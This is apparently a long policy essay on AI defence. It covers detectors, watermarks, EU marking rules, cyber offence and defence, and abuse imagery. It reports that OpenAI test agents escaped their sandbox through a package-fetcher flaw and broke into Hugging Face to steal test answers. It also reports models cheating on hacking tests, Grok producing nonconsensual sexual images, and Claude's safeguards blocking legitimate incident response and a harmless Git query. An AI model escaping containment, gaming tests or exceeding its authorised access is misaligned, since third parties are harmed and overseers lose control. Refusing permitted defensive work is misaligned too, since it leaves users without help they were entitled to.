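A detector is a program that estimates whether a text, image or recording came from AI. Text detectors look for patterns such as words and sentence structures that AI models use often. Image detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. Ordinary chatbots make poor detectors. In the Brennan Center's tests, most couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

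A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of posts on a platform are machine-made, and a detector flags 95 percent of them but also 5 percent of the posts people wrote. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are machine-made, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 posts people wrote. Only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16 percent, are correct.

This arithmetic also applied to the classifiers on hosted models, but a platform's detector can face a very different mix of posts. The next table keeps the 95 percent detection rate and changes the other two figures.

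| Posts that are machine-made | Human posts wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 66 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 percent | 83 percent |

As AI writing becomes more common, a detector's flag is more likely to be correct. It also becomes less useful, because more of the machine-made posts come from people who only wanted help with their spelling. The detector can't distinguish these people from propagandists, or true posts from false ones. A platform that removed every machine-made post would mostly punish harmless users, and it would still leave up lies that people wrote themselves.

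Platforms can do better by judging accounts instead of single posts. Suppose the detector examines 20 posts from each account and flags the account only if at least ten look machine-made. If its errors were independent, it would flag fewer than one in a million human accounts and catch almost every fully automated one. Real errors aren't independent, because the detector will repeatedly flag posts by someone whose natural style resembles AI writing. But combining posts with other evidence, such as whether accounts always share each other's links, greatly reduces the problem. Firms like Graphika also find influence operations this way, since these operations need many accounts to work together and therefore leave more evidence.

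### How a text watermark works

A developer can mark AI text as the model produces it, rather than guess afterwards whether a model wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark the company is adding to its models, which is based on a method from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

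As a simplified example of the check, suppose a text contains 100 places where two words would do equally well, and the key selects one of the two each time. A watermarked text will match the key in all 100 places, while a text written without the key will match in about 50 by chance. If an editor rewrites some of those places without knowing the key, about half of the rewritten choices will still match.

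| Choices rewritten | Expected matches out of 100 | Chance that an unmarked text matches at least as often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Practically zero |
| 60 | 70 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| 90 | 55 | About 1 in 5 |
| All | 50 | About 1 in 2 |

Light editing leaves plenty of evidence, but a complete rewrite removes it. Real watermarks are somewhat more fragile than this, because each choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word can disturb the next few. Short texts are also harder to judge. With only five choices, an unmarked text would match every time by chance in 1 of 32 cases, which is too often to support an accusation. Anthropic says that detection works poorly on short passages, and that facts and computer code leave the model fewer free choices to mark.

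Even a clear match shows only that Claude probably had a part in the text, not whether it wrote the whole thing or heavily edited someone's draft. The check can't detect text from another company's model, which would have a different key, so a platform would have to check each post with every company separately. If ten such checks each had a 1 percent false alarm rate, almost 10 percent of human posts would trigger at least one false alarm.

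Images and sound have more room for a hidden mark. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly alters an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies in ways people can't perceive. The mark can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots.

### Signed records

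A signed provenance record is attached to a file and shows where the file came from. The main standard, C2PA, uses a cryptographic signature, so software can detect whether anyone has changed the record or forged it without the signer's key. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI developers use this standard, so a newspaper could publish a photograph with a record that covers its history from the camera to publication.

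Such a record is hard to forge but easy to remove. It is stored alongside the picture rather than in it, so a screenshot makes a new file without the record, which looks like the billions of pictures that never had one. Signed records are therefore much better at supporting an honest source than at exposing a dishonest one. They also certify only a file's origin, so a signed photograph of a staged scene is still misleading.

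### Open-weight generators and the EU's marking duty

A text watermark is added as the model chooses its words, so whoever runs the model controls whether it is added. The provider can add it to a hosted model's output, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. A developer could try to train the watermark into the weights, but someone with the weights could then try to train it out, as with refusals.

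Open-weight models also make watermarks on text from other companies' models less effective. Infostart points out that running watermarked text through a language model on one's own computer destroys the watermark. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka agrees that rephrasing by another model can remove it, though he thinks this may make the text worse. A propagandist could therefore write an article with the best hosted model and disguise it with a much weaker downloaded one, since small models have paraphrased well for years.

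Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), the duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to those already on the market since December 2. Infostart gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

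Providers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. By November 18, 103 organizations had signed the part on marking, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral (European Commission, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI weren't on the list. The law still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer a generative system in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

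The rules cover open-weight models only in part. AI systems under open-source licenses remain fully subject to Article 50, according to Conventus Law's summary of the Commission's guidelines, though the duty applies to finished systems such as chatbots. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the article doesn't directly cover the underlying general-purpose models, whose developers the Commission only encourages to build in marking. A company that runs DeepSeek's model as a chatbot for European customers must therefore mark its output. But an influence operation that runs the same model on its own machines will ignore the rule, and no regulator is likely to notice.

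Much ordinary propaganda also falls outside the marking rules because it is short. The code does not require watermarks in text under 200 tokens, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) puts at roughly 150 words. The limit is sensible because a watermark in such a short text would be unreliable, but most social media posts fall below it, including the kind that Doppelgänger published by the thousand.

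Article 50 also requires visible labels on deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images or recordings, and on AI-written text about matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and a publisher takes editorial responsibility. This exemption makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI for a first draft, but it would also have applied to the Iranian operation's articles at any European outlet whose editors reviewed and published them without knowing that the reporter didn't exist.

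The duty will probably work best on people who aren't trying hard to deceive. It should expose many students who hand in a chatbot's essay unchanged, and it lets platforms label a large share of harmless AI images automatically. Defenders are behind in detecting individual items from a capable operation with a downloaded model, and better watermarks on hosted models won't change that. Defenders have a better chance of finding the network of accounts behind the material.

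### When real recordings pass for fakes

Fakes can do damage even when nobody believes them. Once people know that AI can imitate any voice, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. Saifuddin, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that they allow people to dismiss real evidence as made up. He thinks the gradual loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes, and election results can't measure that loss.

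Imperfect detectors make this excuse easier to use. Suppose a detector wrongly calls 5 percent of genuine recordings fake. If a politician runs a genuine recording through 20 such detectors with independent errors, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will call it fake, and the politician can publish only that result. Real detectors share some errors, so the chance would be lower, but the politician can also re-record or compress the file and try again.

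Watermarks don't help much, because the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a recording is real. If people come to expect a mark on everything artificial, watermarks could even make an unmarked fake from an open-weight model look more genuine. A signed record of origin from the camera or phone is better evidence, but only if the device can create one and the file keeps it. A secret recording that has passed through three messaging apps probably won't have one. Journalists will usually still have to find out who made the recording, ask for the original and look for somebody else who was in the room, as they did before AI.

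## Cyberattacks: do defenders get good models in time?

The "good guy with an AI" argument should be strongest in hacking, because a company can repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it, while a journalist can only expose a fake recording after it appears. For the argument to hold, defenders need a capable model that will do what they ask, and they need it before attackers have one as good. In July 2026, Hugging Face found during an emergency that the leading models it tried refused its requests.

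### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as 898 problems based on real software flaws. In each, an AI agent gets a known flaw and has to write a working attack. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To see the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products.

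The agents had no direct internet access and could reach the outside only through a program that fetched software packages. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in this program and used it to get online. The agents then worked out that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test and tried to get them.

On Saturday, July 11, the agents got into Hugging Face by uploading a dataset that ran their commands on one of the company's servers. They collected passwords and access keys, gained administrator control of parts of the internal systems, and read the answers in the main database. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*),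 but the agents could replace a failed approach very quickly. They spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of warning signs that its language models had separated from the daily noise in its security records (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that earlier alerts had not always done so.

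The investigators then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and tell real damage from decoys. This meant giving it the attackers' commands and malicious code. They first tried two hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the material because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

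Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords in it, inside the company. The disclosure does not give the amount of time lost to the blocked requests, so it is hard to judge how much harm the safeguards did.

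### Who the attackers were

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it didn't know who was responsible but assumed the attackers had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither was true. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the attackers were its own agents, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been slow to realize this. On July 20, a week after the agents' last recorded action, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI later admitted in a technical report that it had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before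 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

So this was not misuse by a person. Because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, the incident also shows little about how often criminals get past them, but it is much better evidence of what a criminal could do with such a model if the safeguards failed. People have already used AI for real attacks, as the state-backed group GTG-1002 did with Claude. The security company Sysdig also said in July that it had documented the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent.

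AI helped Hugging Face only after the intruders were inside. The company credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the log, though an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis describes the model as "defusing the danger". To get the intruders out and keep them out, Hugging Face closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

### Did safeguards disarm the defenders?

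*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as arguing that American companies have no reason to restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse.

That rule makes sense for reading attack logs. If GLM-5.2 will analyze malicious code for anyone who downloads it, blocking the same request on Claude mostly inconveniences defenders. But the rule wouldn't justify removing every hacking safeguard, because the best hosted models can still do things that open-weight models can't. In the government tests of Kimi K3, for example, only the American models could turn Chrome flaws into full control of the target. Removing safeguards against that kind of work would give attackers an ability they can't yet get from models they can download.

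Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that hosted models are dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may refuse to examine malicious code or the provider may flag the user's account. He wants open-weight models to give every defender the abilities that attackers already have. Forlini points out that Delangue's business depends on open-weight models, yet Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion in its own disclosure. It wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

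Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but argues that AI, like a hammer, can only be made so safe. He calls the case a clear example of open-weight models making defense easier. But it is only one example, and the attack came from a company's private models. Judging whether open-weight models help defenders overall would also require counting the attacks people carry out with them.

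A ban on Chinese models would have made Hugging Face's position worse, because the company would have had to rely on the American models that had blocked its work (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Sherman also accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness for someone to exploit later. Hugging Face ran the model locally, which kept its data private but couldn't rule out a backdoor. Sherman wants security professionals to test which models help them, instead of judging models by their country of origin.

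In the CEPA article, consultant Brian Williamson argues that governments should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models. He thinks restrictions can at best delay this, so the important question is whether defenders have such models too. He gives too little weight to the delay, because even a few months could prevent many break-ins if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

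Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, were more concerned about the attacking models than the defending ones. They cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. The bill's reporting requirement for serious incidents excludes those that occur during structured testing, which is when this attack began.

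### The same skills on both sides

Suppose a hospital's security team wants to know whether its patient-records program is safe. The team searches the code for flaws, then writes a small attack to check whether each suspected flaw is real, since many turn out to be harmless. An intruder would take the same two steps, but would then steal the records instead of repairing the program. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert whom Williamson quotes, makes the same point about networks, though she expects AI to help defenders more in the end.

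A provider that tries to stop people from developing attacks will therefore also block some of the work defenders need to do. Anthropic lets all users of its public models review code for security, look for flaws in their own source code, repair known problems and sort through security alerts. It warns that its classifiers may interrupt people who analyze malicious software or check whether an attack works. Most of the unrestricted work helps prevent break-ins. Analyzing malicious software is essential after a break-in, and this is roughly the stage at which Hugging Face ran into trouble.

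Safeguards can also block work that has little to do with attacks. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, and the error message directed him to a form for security professionals.

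### What favors attackers and defenders

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. He concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so which side it helps more depends on the kind of attack.

Attackers choose the target, need only one way in, and don't have to keep anything running. A bank has to test a fix before installing it because the fix could stop its payments. Large organizations also need approval for changes that an intruder can make in seconds.

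Defenders have advantages too. They decide how to build their networks, can monitor activity inside them, and can keep backups to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. An attacker who gets past the first barrier usually has several more to cross, and each one takes time and may lead to detection.

AI agents weaken the protection of multiple barriers because they can keep trying at each one. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and each attempt at a step has a 20 percent chance of working. An intruder with one attempt at each step has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing all five. With 20 independent attempts at each step, the chance is about 94 percent.

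The defenders' best response is to detect failed attempts. The next table assumes that the intruder keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or a failed one leads the defenders to shut the intrusion down.

| Failed attempts that lead to a shutdown | Chance that the intruder completes all five steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 40 percent |
| 1 in 5 | 5 percent |

AI can help defenders move down this table because it can read thousands of security records that no person has time to read. But someone has to act on the alert. If it comes on Saturday night and no one responds until Monday morning, an attacking agent that tries again every few seconds can do a lot in that time.

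Defenders gain even more if they can fix the flaws before an attack. They need to find the flaws first, which depends partly on how far their models are ahead of the attackers'.

### The capability lag

The capability lag is how long open-weight models take to match the best hosted models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated it at about four months. That July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking alone.

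A gap can persist even while dangerous abilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper over time to train a model of any given ability. They write this as

p = f(i),

where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f is a function that rises over time as training becomes more efficient.

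This has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead too. Pilz and his co-authors note that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Suppose costs kept falling at that rate, and a model with some dangerous hacking ability cost $100 million to train today.

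| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model with that ability | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| What $100 million buys, at today's prices | $100 million of training | $1 billion of training | $10 billion of training |

In four years, a small company could afford to train the dangerous model, but the largest developers would have a much better one by then. Those developers also increase their budgets, which can widen the gap. However, if an ability has a ceiling, their advantage shrinks as they approach it. For example, once a model can find every flaw in a simple program, a better model can't find any more.

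Open weights spread abilities much faster than falling training costs do. A criminal who downloads a model pays only to run it. The lag before criminals get a capable model therefore depends less on what they can afford to train than on when a well-funded company publishes one, and that company may face no pressure from the victims' government.

The performance effect also doesn't protect anyone automatically. To protect a bank, for example, someone has to use a leading developer's model to search the bank's software for flaws before weaker models can find them. Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers help with this, but they warn that it may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where even a much better model may not offer a good defense.

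### A nine-month repair

Suppose a new hosted model can find a serious flaw in a hospital's scheduling system. The system's maker gets early access to the model and finds the flaw at once. Open-weight models can find it four to seven months later. If it takes nine months to write, test and install the repair, the hospital is exposed for two to five months.

| Time from finding the flaw to installing the repair | Exposure if open-weight models take 4 months | Exposure if they take 7 months |
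|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

The head start matters as much as the speed of the repair. If the maker has no early access and starts looking for flaws only when a suitable open-weight model comes out, attackers can start on the same day, and the hospital is exposed for the full nine months. GLM-5.2 was very useful to Hugging Face for investigating an attack that had already happened. But a defender who relies on published models has no lead in finding flaws, because attackers can download the same models.

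The table is optimistic in leaving out attackers who jailbreak the hosted model during those first months. Publishing a repair can also shorten the head start, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If the maker publishes its repair after two months and the hospital installs it after nine, a capable attacker may have seven months to exploit the flaw.

It is pessimistic in another respect, because an exposed hospital may never be attacked, and until the system is repaired, the hospital can disconnect it from the internet or watch it more closely. Neither measure fully replaces the repair, but both can take days instead of months.

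Faster repairs would help no matter how the lag changes. If the hospital could install the repair within four months, it would avoid the exposure in both columns. It would also depend less on when DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI decides to publish its next model.

### Early access for selected defenders

Developers can give defenders a head start by offering them a new model before everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations used its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. Mozilla said Mythos had found many bugs in its software, and suggested that defenders might eventually be able to find them all.

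Mozilla's Firefox browser is a favorable case because most copies update themselves. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, millions of users soon get the fix without needing access to Mythos themselves. This is the best argument for giving a few organizations access first, provided they maintain software that many other people use.

After its accidental attack, OpenAI reported the flaw in the package program to the program's maker, which has fixed it. During the review, OpenAI's models found more flaws in the same program, and the company reported those too. But the number of repaired flaws doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws.

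Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for a wider group, with three levels of access. One level, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, so a company in Hugging Face's position could now get approval for the work that the safeguards blocked. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for this level as individuals. Another level, Red Team Access, covers authorized attempts to break into a client's systems. The models available include Mythos 5.1 and its successor, Mythos 5.2.

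OpenAI added Hugging Face to its equivalent program, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the break-in. It also plans to use another program, Daybreak, to give more defenders access to Astra with looser hacking safeguards.

An access program helps in an emergency only if the defender has joined beforehand. Anthropic's program had existed for three months when Hugging Face's investigators found their requests blocked. A provider could add a fast approval process for companies under attack, but it would have to check each applicant's identity within hours, and an impostor could also claim to be under attack.

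A government can also close a program that a company wants to keep open. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the White House barred foreign nationals from using them, so defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of Anthropic's security customers, who lost the models just as the company was hoping to admit more businesses.

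Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the administration to reverse its decision. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic restored access within weeks, but defenders who had planned around the models could not have known in June that it would.

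Hosted and open-weight models therefore suit different parts of a defender's work. The best hosted models give defenders a head start in finding flaws. A downloaded model is weaker, but it remains available if a provider blocks a request or a government intervenes, and defenders can use it without sending confidential logs outside their own systems. Hugging Face's advice to prepare one in advance is sound even for companies that have early access to Mythos or Astra.

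Giving less restricted models to more defenders also creates a risk that the defenders' own AI may attack someone else, as the July attack showed. AISI reported the same month that all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat in its hacking tests, at rates between 8 and 14 percent. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says they often did so by attacking a system other than their assigned target. A hospital that tells an agent to test its defenses needs to be sure the agent can't reach another hospital's systems, and even OpenAI, with far more expertise, failed to contain its own models.

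### Who is left out

The organizations that most need help are often the least able to use it. Lohn notes that small organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people. In the United States, state and local governments control much of the critical infrastructure, such as water supplies, and the systems are so numerous and varied that defending them all well is difficult.

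A small clinic benefits when a large company repairs a program they both use, but the repair doesn't fix mistakes specific to one organization. At Hugging Face, the agents used unknown flaws along with stolen passwords and ordinary misconfigurations, such as settings that give a program more access than it needs. A software maker can't repair a clinic's own settings, so the clinic has to find these mistakes itself or pay someone to do it.

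A commenter on Hugging Face's announcement pointed out that the company has computing power to spare after an attack, and asked whether a much smaller open-weight model would be good enough for everyone else. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four small specialized computers at a reasonable cost. If that is right, a medium-sized company could prepare as Hugging Face recommends, but a clinic with one part-time technician probably couldn't, because someone has to set up the system, keep it running and understand its findings.

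Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Anthropic's program, but AI may find flaws much faster than they can repair them. Suppose a new model finds 60 serious flaws in a small program that thousands of companies use, and its only maintainer can repair ten a month. If open-weight models match the new model within four months, attackers can start using them to find the 20 flaws that remain. If the models take seven months, the maintainer will have repaired all 60 a month earlier.

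A second volunteer would help this maintainer more than a better model would, because two people could finish in three months. AI can also write many of the repairs, but someone who knows the program still has to check that they don't break anything. Companies that rely on the program could pay for that time.

Hospitals usually can't fix the software in their own equipment. If a scanner runs on old software, the hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to issue an update, and some manufacturers have closed or no longer support that scanner. Installing an update also means taking the scanner out of use while patients are waiting. With access to Mythos, the hospital could learn more about the scanner's flaws, but it would still face all of these obstacles. A manufacturer with early access could do more if it were also required to keep its older machines secure.

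## Sexual imagery and biological weapons: harms that are hard to undo

The "good guy with an AI" argument accepts that some attacks will succeed while defenders catch up. That is much harder to accept when the harm can't be repaired. A hospital can often restore records lost to a hacker from a backup, but nobody can undo the harm to a teenager whose classmates have seen a fake nude picture of her, or bring back people killed by a biological weapon.

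People already use AI to make large numbers of sexual images. Each one can harm someone as soon as it is made or shared, usually before the victim knows about it. Biological attacks are rare, but a single successful one could kill a great many people.

### Altered image models

Many image and video models have open weights. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bommasani noted that this is one of the clearest cases of marginal risk.

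The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65 percent of them were in the most serious category under British law. The IWF counted 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

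Desmarais (2026) reports that the combined total of images and videos rose by 14 percent in 2025. Since there were hardly any videos the year before, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, before rising sharply in 2026. The IWF can count only what its analysts see, so its figures depend on where they look and what people report. AI-made material remains a small share of the material they handle. Still, the increase from 13 videos to 3,443 is probably too large to be mainly the result of more searching.

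A synthetic image can have a real victim. The IWF warns that people can fine-tune models on photographs of actual abuse, so survivors may appear in new images years after the abuse ended. Other offenders start from ordinary pictures of children. British police and the IWF now advise parents not to post pictures of their children publicly. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI images the IWF assessed in 2025.

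Developers can leave sexual images out of a model's training data, but this is likely to achieve less than filtering out dangerous biology, because many people who want abuse images already have a collection to train the model on.

Having a better model than the offender doesn't help the victim either, because the offender makes the sexual image on a private computer, and nobody else can intervene until it appears somewhere.

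### What removal can repair

Defenders therefore concentrate on stopping images from spreading. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records that analysts confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material that year and added 317,101 new images and videos to a list of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. Platforms can compare uploads with the list and automatically block known images, whether they came from a camera, a hosted model or a downloaded model.

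The list saves analysts a great deal of work when the same image circulates for years, because they have to assess it only once. It is much less useful against new images, because somebody has to find each one before its fingerprint can go on the list, and by then the offender may have made others. Software can also look for signs of abuse in unfamiliar pictures, but it will miss some abusive images and flag some innocent family photographs.

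Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove, even if nobody has shared the images yet. Reporting an image early may get it blocked before it spreads. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the image had been faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these fakes involved AI.

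Removing an image can spare the victim further exposure, but it can't make people forget what they saw or delete the copies they saved. A girl whose picture has circulated at her school may never find out who kept a copy.

Realistic fakes also make it harder to help other children. When investigators find an abuse image, they need to know whether it shows a real child who is still in danger. IWF analysts say they often recognize an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim whose likeness it uses. Any time investigators spend looking for a child who doesn't exist delays the search for real victims. Offenders can also claim that genuine evidence against them is AI-made, just as politicians can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

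### Grok

Keeping the weights private doesn't help if the hosted model will make the images. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found they could tell Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualize pictures of real women and children, without having to alter the model. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped people make millions of nonconsensual sexual images, but doesn't identify who counted them. Several countries restricted access to X over such images, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

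According to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), X responded in mid-January by saying it would stop Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes. It would also block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where this is illegal, which left open what users elsewhere could do. The British regulator, Ofcom, welcomed the limits but continued its investigation into what had gone wrong.

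A company that hosts its model can make such a repair, but it still has to choose to. X announced its limits after a public outcry, when many of the images were already circulating.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise putting defenses outside the model, but this works less well for sexual images than for phishing. Platforms often remove these images too late, so it makes more sense for the model to refuse to generate them, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for images of children.

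### What the EU has banned

The Grok scandal led the European Parliament to insist on a ban, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate or manipulate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

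*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, says a company may not offer an AI system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make this kind of sexual imagery. The company also may not offer a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such imagery "without significant technical modification", unless the company has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this and corrects misuse that people report. A company doesn't break the law merely because someone could misuse its model. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training and filtering the output. William Fry doubts that a line in the terms of use would be enough.

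A model can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented, so the provider of a general image tool will probably have to block all realistic sexual images of recognizable people or find a way to check consent. Such a block would have covered the images Grok was generating.

The ban is less effective against altered open-weight models. A developer might comply by releasing a model that refuses, even if others soon remove the refusals. Regulators will have to decide what counts as a "significant" modification when a free program can remove a text model's refusals in minutes. The European Commission has published draft guidelines, with comments open until January 8, 2027.

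National criminal law still largely governs private, non-professional use of models. Britain, which is outside the EU, has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, but police still have to find the offenders.

The Commission has started with the places where people find "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Making the apps harder to find could help a good deal, because a schoolboy who can't find one is unlikely to set up an image model at home. But enforcement may be patchy. Critics cited by Attack of the Fanboy warn that many national authorities lack the legal powers they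 need, and that victims will have to prove they are identifiable before the law protects them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Image models produce the harmful sexual imagery itself, while a language model can only provide advice to someone who wants a biological weapon. That person still has to do the laboratory work, and written tests of biological knowledge don't show how much the advice would help.

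In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

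The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 18.8 percent | 40.4 percent |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 55.3 percent | 68.8 percent |

The difference in the first row is one person, so it doesn't show that AI hindered people. So few people finished that the trial couldn't have reliably detected even a large benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

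They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it. The participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

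The participants' behavior helps explain why AI didn't help them more. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because watching somebody handle equipment teaches things that text can't. The models also gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and novices often couldn't tell they were wrong. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

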